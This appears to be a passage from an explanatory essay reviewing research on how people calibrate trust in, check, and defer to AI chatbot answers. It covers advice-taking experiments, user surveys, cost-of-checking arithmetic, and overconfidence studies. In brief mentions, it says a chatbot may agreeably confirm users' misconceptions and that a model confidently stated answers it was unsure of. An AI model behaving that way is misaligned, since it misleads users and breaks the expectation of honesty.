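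A subtler cue is whether the adviser agrees with answers the person already feels sure about. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested this by showing people two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and asking which contained more. Participants answered, rated their confidence, received advice from one of four virtual advisers, and answered again. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half of the 46 participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half heard no tone.

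Across all participants, people rated the more accurate advisers higher and were more influenced by their advice. Hearing the tone made no detectable difference to either effect. Among the 23 people without feedback, there was only weak evidence that they rated the accurate advisers higher, but those advisers did influence their answers more.

Some arithmetic shows how agreement can stand in for feedback. If the two parties make their errors independently and there are only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

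Agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the chance that the person's first answer is right, and b is the chance that the adviser is right. Participants' first answers were right about 70% of the time, so they would agree with the better advisers on 62% of questions and with the worse ones on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point difference in agreement, which is hard to spot.

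Agreement is more informative about an adviser when the person is confident. On questions where the person has a 95% chance of being right, the agreement rates would be 77% and 59%, a difference of 18 points. On questions where the person is guessing, both rates are 50%, so agreement gives no information about the adviser. People therefore do best to give agreement more weight when they feel sure, provided their confidence is a reasonable guide to their accuracy. But they learn most about an adviser from questions they could have answered alone, and least from questions where they need help.

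The method fails when the adviser tends to make the same mistakes as the person. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied how often advisers agreed with participants independently of how often the advisers were right. Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent and showed no sign of rating accurate advisers higher, although accuracy had a small effect on whose advice they followed. Even participants who heard the feedback tone gave advisers some credit for agreeing with them.

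In a third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one agreed more often when participants were confident and another when they were unsure. Without feedback, participants gave their highest ratings to the adviser who agreed more when they were confident. With feedback, they preferred the one who agreed more when they were unsure, whose advice was therefore more informative.

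Chatbots could plausibly meet both conditions. A model trained on people's writing may share its users' misconceptions, and Jones and colleagues list agreeableness among the features of AI assistants that could lead to misplaced trust. A user who believes a common myth and hears it confirmed would become more confident in both the myth and the chatbot.

Expectations also affect what people learn from experience. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes experiments in which people were too optimistic about their advisers. Such optimism can persist after an adviser makes mistakes because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. When the researchers gave participants accurate expectations of each adviser at the start, the excess optimism disappeared. A new user who expects a chatbot to be nearly infallible may likewise explain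 away its first few errors.

### What ChatGPT users report

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people about hallucinations, which are false but plausible-sounding statements by a language model. Almost all the respondents were in Germany or Switzerland, and most used language models at least once a week. They answered in December 2024 and early January 2025, so their experience was with versions of ChatGPT that are now about two years old.

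Of the 187 participants who used such models, 68% said they had personally come across hallucinations. When asked how this had affected their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% reported a minor fall and 31% a significant one. The "unchanged" answer covers people who had learned nothing from the errors as well as people who were already wary, such as the participant who had been very sceptical from the beginning.

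Ryser and colleagues conclude that people recalibrated their trust according to the situation. Some participants' responses fit that description, but only 11% of participants said they consciously adjusted their trust to the circumstances, and 25% said they considered the consequences of a mistake when deciding whether to check. One participant trusted the AI's answers completely when it was "ok to be wrong", and only 70 to 80% when they had to be correct. Taken literally, that is poor calibration, because the importance of a question doesn't change the chance that the answer is right. But the participant may have been loosely describing when they bothered to check. Another participant's rule was more useful. They checked more when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed less logical.

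The survey cannot show whether people followed their own rules. More than a third (38%) said they always verified what they received, yet some of them also accepted AI summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

At least two participants seem to have lost trust after seeing an example of a hallucination in the survey, rather than through using AI. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This person had learned that AI could be wrong, but not when it was likely to be wrong.

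### Lower trust or better judgment

Ryser and colleagues questioned people only once, and they recommend following users over time. If yearly polls of software developers found that more of them were using AI while fewer trusted its accuracy, supporters of the learning argument could reasonably say that developers had met its errors and drawn the right conclusion.

Average trust could also fall for other reasons. Enthusiasts tend to adopt a technology first, so the average can drop as more sceptical people join them, even if nobody has changed their mind. Developers may also have started giving the AI harder tasks, on which it fails more often. Following the same individuals and asking about the same tasks would address both problems, but it would not show whether people had become better at telling good answers from bad ones.

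Suppose two developers each ask an AI 100 questions, 50 about a popular programming language and 50 about an obscure one. The AI is right 90% of the time about the popular language and 50% of the time about the obscure one. Both start out expecting 90% accuracy on every question. The AI's overall accuracy is 70%, so they are overconfident by 20 percentage points on average.

After a year of errors, the first developer expects 70% on every question, while the second expects 90% on the popular language and 50% on the obscure one. A survey that asked how much they trusted the AI's accuracy overall would get the same answer from both. Both are also well calibrated, since the first developer's 70% matches the share of answers that are right. But if each has time to check 50 answers, the first has no reason to choose one answer over another and would on average check 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The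 second would check the answers about the obscure language, which include 25 of the 30 wrong ones.

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants resemble the first developer, but many went too far and rejected a forecaster that was better than them. The spacecraft students are more like the second developer. They had learned to watch for missed alarms in particular, but the test was too short to show how long that would last.

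### Errors that go unnoticed

When users believe a wrong answer, they experience it as another success. If a chatbot typically gets 30% of legal questions wrong, someone who asks it twenty would receive about six wrong answers. If they have a one-in-ten chance of noticing each error, there is a 54% chance that they will notice none and conclude that the chatbot is good at law. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to rely less on a misleading chatbot only when they saw the correct answers afterwards.

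The errors people notice are also unrepresentative of the errors AI makes. Of the participants in the hallucination survey who had met false answers, 58% said they recognised them chiefly by the poor quality of the content. One participant checked answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear. Checking this way catches clumsy errors but misses well-written ones, which are the most dangerous errors a fluent AI makes.

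People also notice more errors in subjects they know. Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot 100 questions about medicines and 100 about tax, and it gets 10 wrong in each. The pharmacist spots nine of the medicine errors but only one of the tax errors. Based on the errors they spotted, they would think the chatbot was 91% accurate on medicines and 99% accurate on tax, when it was 90% accurate on both. They would then become less careful about its tax answers and check its medicine answers more closely, even though they would probably have caught those errors anyway.

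## The view that less checking is the right response to better AI

Both of the previous views treat checking as a good habit that AI use either weakens or strengthens. Supporters of a third view reply that nobody can judge whether people check enough without knowing how much they should check. Someone who used to recompute every figure a chatbot produced and now recomputes one in ten may have become lazy, or may have noticed that the figures are nearly always right.

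On this view, people should usually accept answers from a system that is more accurate than they are, and check them only when checking is likely to be worth the effort. Even Shaw and Nave, who coined the term "cognitive surrender", accept that deferring can be the best policy, for instance when assessing risks or working with very large amounts of data. A drop in checking therefore doesn't prove that people's confidence is poorly calibrated.

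### Deferring to a better judge

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the philosophical case for this view, which was first made about human experts. According to the "track-record argument", if an authority reliably outperforms someone, that person is most likely to be right if they believe what the authority believes. Mixing in their own weaker reasons would only lower their accuracy. Lange applies the term "AI preemptionism" to the position that the AI's answer should replace the user's own reasons instead of being added to them.

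Deferring to a more accurate AI only some of the time can lower a person's accuracy. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a person on 70%, and they make their errors independently. Over 1,000 questions, they disagree on 320, and the AI is right on 285 of those. Someone who always sides with the AI gets 950 right. Someone who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin gets 825, and someone who always sticks to their own answer gets 700.

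By the same arithmetic, people should still overrule a better AI on some questions. When a person has a 99% chance of being right, they will be right in about 84% of their disagreements with the AI. But if they feel 99% sure and are right only 80% of the time, the AI will be right in about 83% of those disagreements. People who defer to a better system therefore still need well-calibrated confidence in their own answers to know when not to defer.

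Lange rejects full preemptionism for related reasons. An authority may not have considered everything the user knows, and users who have seen its excellent record may assume that it has. Lange, like Shaw, notes that AI output contains few signs of uncertainty. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is also left with no basis for further reasoning.

Lange instead proposes treating the AI's answer as a strong reason among others. Users would defer to it unless the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they know something the AI plausibly didn't consider. For example, a person who forgot to tell a chatbot about their stomach ulcer should not simply take the painkiller it recommends.

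So even a critic of full deference would not expect people to check everything. But users have to stay alert enough to recognise the four exceptions, and Lange concedes that this is demanding in practice.

### When a check is worth its cost

Deferring to an answer and checking it are compatible, since a person can plan to use the AI's figure and still look it up first. Whether they should look it up is a question of cost. A simple rule is to check when

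p × h × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, h is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a shop owner uses an AI to work out the tax on large orders. Each mistake costs $500. A check takes a few minutes, worth $5, and catches 80% of mistakes. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8 on average, so the owner should check. At an error rate of 0.5%, a check saves only $2 on average, which is less than the time is worth. Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 1.25%.

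An owner is right to stop checking after an update cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%. A researcher who recorded only how often the owner checked would see a fall from 100% to zero and might well call it complacency. But if a mistake cost $5,000, the owner should keep checking, because a check would save $20 even at the lower error rate.

Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose the AI gets 20% of orders shipped abroad wrong, so that checking one of them saves $80 on average. If the owner has 1,000 orders, 20 of which go abroad, and the AI makes five mistakes in all, four of them will typically be among those 20. Checking all 1,000 orders would cost $5,000 and save $2,000, while checking only the 20 would cost $100 and save $1,600. Knowing where the errors fall is therefore worth more to the owner than knowing the average error rate, and an owner who checks only 2% of the orders may be an excellent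 judge of the AI.

The rule leaves out the possibility that a check replaces a right answer with a wrong one, which happens when people reject good advice. It also leaves out the practice that checking provides, which was Bainbridge's concern about plant operators.

More seriously, the rule requires people to know p, and checking is one of the main ways they find out. If someone checks n answers thoroughly and finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. An office worker who has checked forty spreadsheet formulas and found no errors can rule out an error rate above about 7%, but not one of 5%. Showing that the rate is below the shop owner's break-even point would take about 240 checks without an error. The rate may also change when the company behind the AI replaces the model or the user moves on to harder questions, and a person who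 never checks is unlikely to notice. So an occasional check can be worth making even when the rule wouldn't justify it for that answer alone.

### How often current models are wrong

Measured error rates fall on both sides of the shop owner's break-even point, depending on the questions and on what counts as an error. Aigazine reported OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2, a model about a year old, on prompts designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of its claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is larger because a response usually makes many claims. With the shop owner's costs, checking a single claim would save $3.20 on average and checking a whole response about $23. Someone who needs only one date from the response can reasonably trust it, but should read the whole response carefully before forwarding it to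 a client.

Newer models appear to make fewer errors, though companies don't always measure how often errors occur in everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an older model, and OpenAI warns that error rates in these conversations are much higher than in normal use. OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), gave each score as "the maximum at any effort", so a user on a faster setting may get less accurate answers. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

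Error rates can be far higher on hard questions. If a model answered 60% of difficult factual questions correctly and said it was unsure about another 13%, it would get the remaining 27% wrong. At that rate, a check would save the shop owner $108.

A model that gives more right answers can also give more wrong ones, because it may attempt questions that another model would decline. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, but only 15th on a measure of how often models decline to answer instead of answering wrongly. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

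This matters to users because a model's answers can mislead them only when it gives one. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, and its successor answers 65 correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 20. The successor is more accurate overall, but 19% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 14% before. Users also can't rely on the wording of an answer to judge whether it is wrong. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

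On everyday questions, though, even the year-old error rates are far below those in many experiments on overreliance, where researchers plant errors in half or more of the AI's answers. A participant who follows such an AI may be applying a habit that works well with the chatbot they use at home.

### Ignoring good advice

If people generally relied too little on good advice, less checking and more deference would improve their accuracy. Psychologists have long found that people give their own opinions too much weight. In an experiment, researchers at the universities of Milano-Bicocca and Pavia measured how much accuracy people lose by doing this.

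In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) showed 89 people a cloud of moving dots for half a second and asked which way most of the dots were heading. Participants marked a direction and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's direction and confidence, made a final choice, and learned the right answer. Each participant completed 54 rounds with each of seven advisers, one adviser at a time. The researchers based the advisers on each participant's own results, making one, for example, 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and another 20 points less accurate.

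The advisers were on average about as accurate as the participants, so moving halfway towards the advice would have been sensible. In the first of two experiments, participants moved 36% of the way. For example, someone who marked 40 degrees and then saw an adviser mark 60 would typically settle on about 47. The advice still raised accuracy from 42% to 51%.

People missed the most potential improvement when the advice was best. With the more accurate adviser, they gained 16 points but still finished 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better by copying every answer. They also finished 12 points below a statistical model that made the best use of the same information.

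Not knowing how accurate the adviser was explains only part of this. Participants correctly rated that adviser as more accurate than themselves, though they put the gap at about 10 points instead of 20. In the second experiment, the researchers told them the adviser's actual accuracy and their own before they started. They still moved only 35% of the way on average, and with the best adviser they fell 10 points short of the model. Overall, their use of advice was not significantly closer to optimal. In a University of Milano-Bicocca press release on the study, *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), the researchers compare this to admitting that an adviser usually knows more, but "not in this particular case".

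Poor calibration seems to be part of the problem. In the first experiment, participants were on average 69% confident in their initial answers, but only 46% of those answers were right, even though participants saw the correct answer after every round. The most overconfident participants discounted advice the most. So overrating their own judgment may lead some people to underuse an AI and others to fail to check it.

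It's less clear that people treat chatbots this way. The advisers in the dots experiment gave a direction and a confidence rating but no argument, and participants had already committed to an answer. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found little reluctance to follow a chatbot's advice in a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter such as their health with the chatbot model GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, although doing so did not improve their well-being.

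People may also treat an algorithm differently from a peer. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people ranked US states by number of airline passengers and rightly judged an algorithm's advice better than their own opinion. But people may stop deferring to an algorithm once they see it make mistakes, as Dietvorst and colleagues found with the same task.

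*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting advice as a general habit. Participants would earn more in the laboratory by taking more advice, but they learned their habits in a world where trusting the wrong person can do serious harm. The same risk arguably applies to trusting an AI company that has something to sell. This could justify some initial wariness, but it is a weaker reason to keep discounting an adviser after watching it outperform you for dozens of rounds.

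### Rare errors are easier to miss

The checking rule treats h, the chance that a check catches an error, as constant even as errors become rarer. Defenders of checking reply that h falls. Their best evidence comes from people searching pictures for things that are rarely there, as airport baggage screeners do.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom found a tool gave up sooner, often in less time than it usually takes to find one.

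Some of these misses may have been mistaken keypresses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people change their last response and found that they often knew they had just pressed the wrong key. But hasty keypresses can't easily explain the misses in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), which slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists reviewed the same cases in a session where half of them showed cancer, they missed 12%.

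Reliable machines have a similar effect on the people who supervise them, at least when those people are busy. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated aid watched for engine faults. People noticed 33% of the faults the aid missed when it caught a steady share of them, and 82% when its performance alternated between good and poor every ten minutes. People whose only task was to watch the engine caught the aid's failures very well, however steady it was. Because the aid caught at most 87.5% of the faults, the experiment is better evidence about steadiness and workload than about very rare errors. The spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues is closer to the case of rare errors, because the students who missed the silent fault most often were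 those whose aid had never failed before.

People can miss a larger share of errors but fewer errors in total when there are fewer to find. In 1,000 of Wolfe and colleagues' displays, people would miss 35 of 500 tools if half the displays contained one, and 3 of 10 if one in a hundred did. Likewise, people who use an AI that makes far fewer mistakes will usually end up with fewer mistakes in their work, even if they become worse at spotting them.

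How far this applies to chatbots depends on how people check. The closest evidence on text is *Hacking the Human* (2018), in which Sawyer and Hancock had people process 300 email messages each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. But a suspicious email often contains a visible clue, such as an odd address, whereas a false date in a chatbot's answer looks like a true one, so a reader may miss it however common such errors are. Someone who looks up every citation or tests every piece of code doesn't need to notice anything odd, so the rarity of errors should matter much less, provided they keep doing it. Rarity is most likely to harm the usual kind of check, which is reading the answer through to see if anything looks wrong.

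Under the decision rule, that kind of check can stop being worth its cost. Suppose 2% of the shop owner's answers contain errors, but the owner's reading now catches 45% of them instead of 80%. The expected saving falls from $8 to $4.50, which is less than the $5 cost. The owner should therefore find a better way to check or stop checking, because more reading of the same kind would waste money. The greater danger is to calibration, if the owner keeps reading and still believes that it catches 80% of errors. They would expect 0.4% of the checked answers to be wrong, but 1.1% would be. The difference hardly matters for one shop, but a bank that processed a million such answers a year would expect to miss 4,000 errors and would actually miss 11,000.

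## Does AI help make people surer than they should be?

AI often makes people more accurate, so a rise in their confidence doesn't by itself show that their calibration got worse. If a chatbot lifts someone's score from 50% to 70% and their confidence from 60% to 80%, they are overconfident by 10 points both with and without it. Researchers have to measure both confidence and accuracy, with and without the AI, to find out whether it makes people surer than they should be.

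Three teams have tested whether AI help makes people overconfident, with very different results. Overconfidence stayed about the same on law-school reasoning problems, rose slightly on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and rose by more than 60 points on questions about films. Most of the difference probably comes from how often the AI was wrong.

### Twenty reasoning problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked 246 people in the US to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared next to a chat window with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence after each answer and, at the end, estimated how many of the 20 they had solved.

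Participants using ChatGPT solved an average of 12.98 problems. Other researchers had tested 3,543 people on the same problems without AI, and that group averaged 9.45, so ChatGPT seems to have added about three and a half points. But the participants thought they had solved an average of 16.50, which Fernandes and colleagues call an overestimate of about four points.

The participants' other estimates help to explain the mistake. They thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. They thought they would have solved 11.6 without it, about two more than the norm group managed. They overrated the AI even more than themselves. Someone who copies answers from a tool they believe is nearly 90% accurate will expect a score of 17 or 18.

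In written comments, 145 of the 246 participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, for example by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that there was usually just one exchange per question. The logs contain about 2.4 messages per problem, but roughly three quarters of those messages were copies of the question text. Copying wasn't a bad strategy, since ChatGPT alone scored slightly higher than the average participant who used it, but participants wrongly expected it to earn them 17 points.

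The norm group is a weaker comparison for confidence than for scores. Other researchers had recruited its members years earlier and asked them how many problems they had solved, whereas the new version of the question began with "Using the AI". In a statistical model based on this comparison, the general tendency to overestimate was about twice as high with AI as without it.

For Study 2, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group and promised both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. They analysed the results of 245 people with ChatGPT and 207 without it. On average, the people with ChatGPT solved 13.31 problems and thought they had solved 17.13, while those without it solved 9.71 and thought they had solved 13.62. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost the same amount, 3.8 points with ChatGPT and 3.9 without.

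In Study 2, ChatGPT raised people's scores and their opinion of their scores about equally. People's confidence ratings after each answer suggest that AI may even have reduced overconfidence. With ChatGPT, average confidence was about 85 out of 100 and 67% of answers were right, a difference of 18 points. Without it, confidence was about 75 and 49% of answers were right, a difference of 27. The scale ran from "unsure" to "certain", so a rating of 85 needn't mean that the person saw an 85% chance of being right. Still, nothing in the study suggests that AI made people more overconfident.

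Koch summarises these experiments as showing that the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI. Study 1 supports that reading, but the comparison group in Study 2 doesn't. Study 2 warrants caution, partly because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited to work without AI but only 5 of the 250 recruited to work with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. These exclusions could have changed the no-AI group's average score, its average estimate or both.

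AI also made no detectable difference to discrimination, which is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUC was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without, where chance is 0.5. People with ChatGPT averaged a confidence of 86 on right answers and 83 on wrong ones, a gap that would be little help in deciding which answers to recheck.

### Why weak performers no longer stood out

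Without AI, the people who do worst on a test usually overestimate their scores the most, while the best performers overestimate theirs only a little or even underestimate them. Psychologists call this the Dunning–Kruger effect. The usual explanation is that people need the same skills to solve a problem and to notice when they have solved it wrongly.

The effect is easy to produce by accident, because anyone who scores near zero can hardly underestimate their score. Fernandes and colleagues therefore used a model that separates a general tendency to overestimate from ignorance of one's own ability:

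Share right = Φ(θ)

Share the person thinks is right = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is the person's skill, b is the overestimation that everyone in the group shares, and σ reflects how poorly people know their own skill. The function Φ converts the result into a proportion, with zero becoming 50%. When σ is 1, everyone overestimates by the same amount on the skill scale. When σ is larger, estimates bunch in the middle, so weak performers overestimate more than strong ones.

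In the norm group, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78, so someone who got 16% of the problems right would guess 33%, and someone who got 84% right would guess 76%. In the group that used ChatGPT, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01, so people with those same scores would guess 29% and 92%, which means the stronger performer would overestimate their score instead of underestimating it. Study 2 gave a similar result, with σ at 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it.

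Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared with AI, but in the raw scores it only shrank. In Study 1, the lowest-scoring group overestimated its score by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. In Study 2, the standardised difference between the lowest and highest groups was about half as large with AI as without it.

ChatGPT also narrowed the spread of scores. In Study 1, 136 of the 246 participants solved 14, 15 or 16 problems, and nobody solved more than 16. When most people take their answers from the same source, a low score is weaker evidence of their own skill, so the scores show less of a link between skill and overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how they had done.

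Their other well-known finding is that people who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores more. The questionnaire they used to measure AI literacy also covered participants' ability to appraise AI critically and their practical use of it. In Aalto's article, Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small correlation. The correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2, or about 4% of the variation. Critical appraisal and practical use had weaker links to overestimation, and only one of those four correlations (two per study) was clearly different from zero. People also rated their own AI literacy, and someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may well overrate their test score too, without either causing the other. The result still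 counts against the idea that people who feel knowledgeable about AI are better judges of their work with it. But the researchers didn't teach anyone about AI, so the result doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

### An AI that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave decided in advance which AI answers would be wrong, rather than relying on the model's own mistakes, as the law-school study did with GPT-4o. They could then compare how people responded to good and bad advice on the same questions. Their three main experiments and a small online replication included 1,372 people.

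The researchers used seven puzzles from a reworded Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people answer that the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10. Participants with AI could choose to consult GPT-4o about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation.

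In Study 1, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and 238 could use the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

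The 79.8% figure overstates how much harm the advice did. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer as the chatbot, so many who "followed" it would have made that mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points on puzzles where the chatbot's advice was wrong, although people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot affected answers only when people consulted it, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations, and correct advice led to about 46 more.

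At the end, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers. The average was 65.3% among people working alone and 77.0% among those with the chatbot, a difference of 11.7 points. Part of that difference was justified. About half of the chatbot's answers were right, so its users got about 51% of the puzzles right, roughly 5 points more than people working alone. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by about 26 points with the chatbot, compared with 19.5 points without it.

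People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not detectably less confident than those who received fewer. Participants who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice in Study 1, but not in Study 2.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

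In both sets of experiments, people with an AI had little reason to leave a question blank. Outside the laboratory, people who don't know the answer to a question often do best to decline to answer. A pharmacist who doesn't know whether two medicines interact, for example, should say so. But people have to notice that they don't know enough before they can decline, and a chatbot that always gives an answer may keep them from noticing.

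Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person saw the same six questions about visual details in films and could answer or decline. Blank responses counted as declining, but a tentative guess such as "green?" counted as an answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would tend to make them up. One question was which pet a character called Asenath has in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The pet is a cat, but the AI named a monkey, a falcon or a dove.

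In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so for Study 1b the researchers stored three of its replies to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. In that study, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and those with access declined 3%.

Study 2 added confidence ratings. When nobody was paid for accuracy, people with AI were far more confident than those without it but got only 10% of the questions right. People without AI knew that they knew little about these films, and their average confidence nearly matched their accuracy. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that they would otherwise have got right.

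The 10% figure is close to what people would have scored by copying the AI's replies. Two of the 18 stored replies contained something that counted as correct under the researchers' marking rules. One said that a turtle was green, and the other said that a football team wore white, although it got the trim wrong. Someone who copied every reply would have scored between about 6% and 11%, depending on how strictly the marker treated the white kit. In the experiments with stored replies and no payment for accuracy, the groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

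Asking people how confident they are may make them more likely to answer. In Study 2, people without AI or payment declined only 17% of the questions, far fewer than in the earlier experiments, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence ratings encouraged them to guess. In Study 3, which had no confidence ratings, people without AI or payment declined 32% of the questions, and those with AI declined 2%.

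People in these experiments had to request the AI's advice, which may have affected the results by making them feel committed to using it. In Study 4, the advice appeared next to each question without being requested, as an AI summary does above search results. When people weren't paid for accuracy, they declined to answer 35% of the questions without advice and 1% with it, and the share of right answers fell from 27% to 7%. Evidently, an AI's answer can make people less likely to say "I don't know" even when they didn't ask for it.

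None of the three teams compared AI with another source of ready answers, such as a website or a friend. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things, so some of the effect may come from having a ready answer from any source. They suggest AI could be riskier because it gives one decisive answer, while a search may turn up sources that disagree.

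### Payment, feedback and deadlines

Participants in online experiments earn little and may not care much about getting film trivia right. If that were the main reason they accepted the AI's answers, paying them for accuracy should have largely removed the effect.

Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing if they declined to answer. In Study 3 the researchers reminded people of these terms before every question. Payment raised the share of questions that people with AI declined from 2% to 8%, and the share they got right from 11% to 16%. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3. But people without AI declined 41% of the questions under the same terms, so the AI's effect was about as large as it had been without payment.

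Accepting the AI's answers cost people money. The average person with AI got 16% of answers right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, and so would lose about 36 cents over the six questions. The average person without AI would lose about 3 cents, and someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

When the advice appeared automatically, payment raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14% and the share of questions people declined to answer from 1% to 7%. Payment also reduced overconfidence among people with AI in Study 2, from about 66 points to 56, mainly because they got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI had made people less willing to use their own judgment, but not less able to. The researchers note that the payments were small, and that larger payments or a risk to someone's reputation might have a stronger effect.

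In Study 3 by Shaw and Nave, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. This raised how often they rejected the chatbot's wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%). The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong advice therefore grew from about 8 points to 34, meaning they got better at telling the two apart.

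But people were also trying harder in general. Each participant faced one puzzle without the chatbot, and payment and feedback raised the share who solved it from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was wrong, people with payment and feedback solved 45.5% of the puzzles, about 19 percentage points fewer than without it. For people without payment and feedback, the drop was about 12 points. So payment and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong advice, but a misleading chatbot still lowered their success rate by at least as much. Because the same participants got both, we can't tell from this experiment which of the two helped.

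Shaw and Nave also expected people to rely on AI more when short of time. In Study 2, a 30-second limit on each puzzle lowered the share of people who solved the puzzle without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it didn't make participants consult the chatbot more often. They followed its wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But the limit made them worse at finding a better answer. Across all the experiments, Shaw and Nave calculate that people who consulted the chatbot and got wrong advice rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, but only 6.2% of the time under the limit. In another 13.8% of cases under the limit, they rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong.

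### How the AI's error rate changes the answer

Participants were probably used to chatbots that make far fewer mistakes than the ones in these experiments. In most cases, unlike in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, nobody told them which answers were wrong, so they had little chance to adjust.

Marcoccia and colleagues also used a fairly weak model, Step 3.5 Flash. In July 2026 they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed to identify the car that one character drives, but they often answered the other questions correctly. The researchers say nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces judgment suspension as much.

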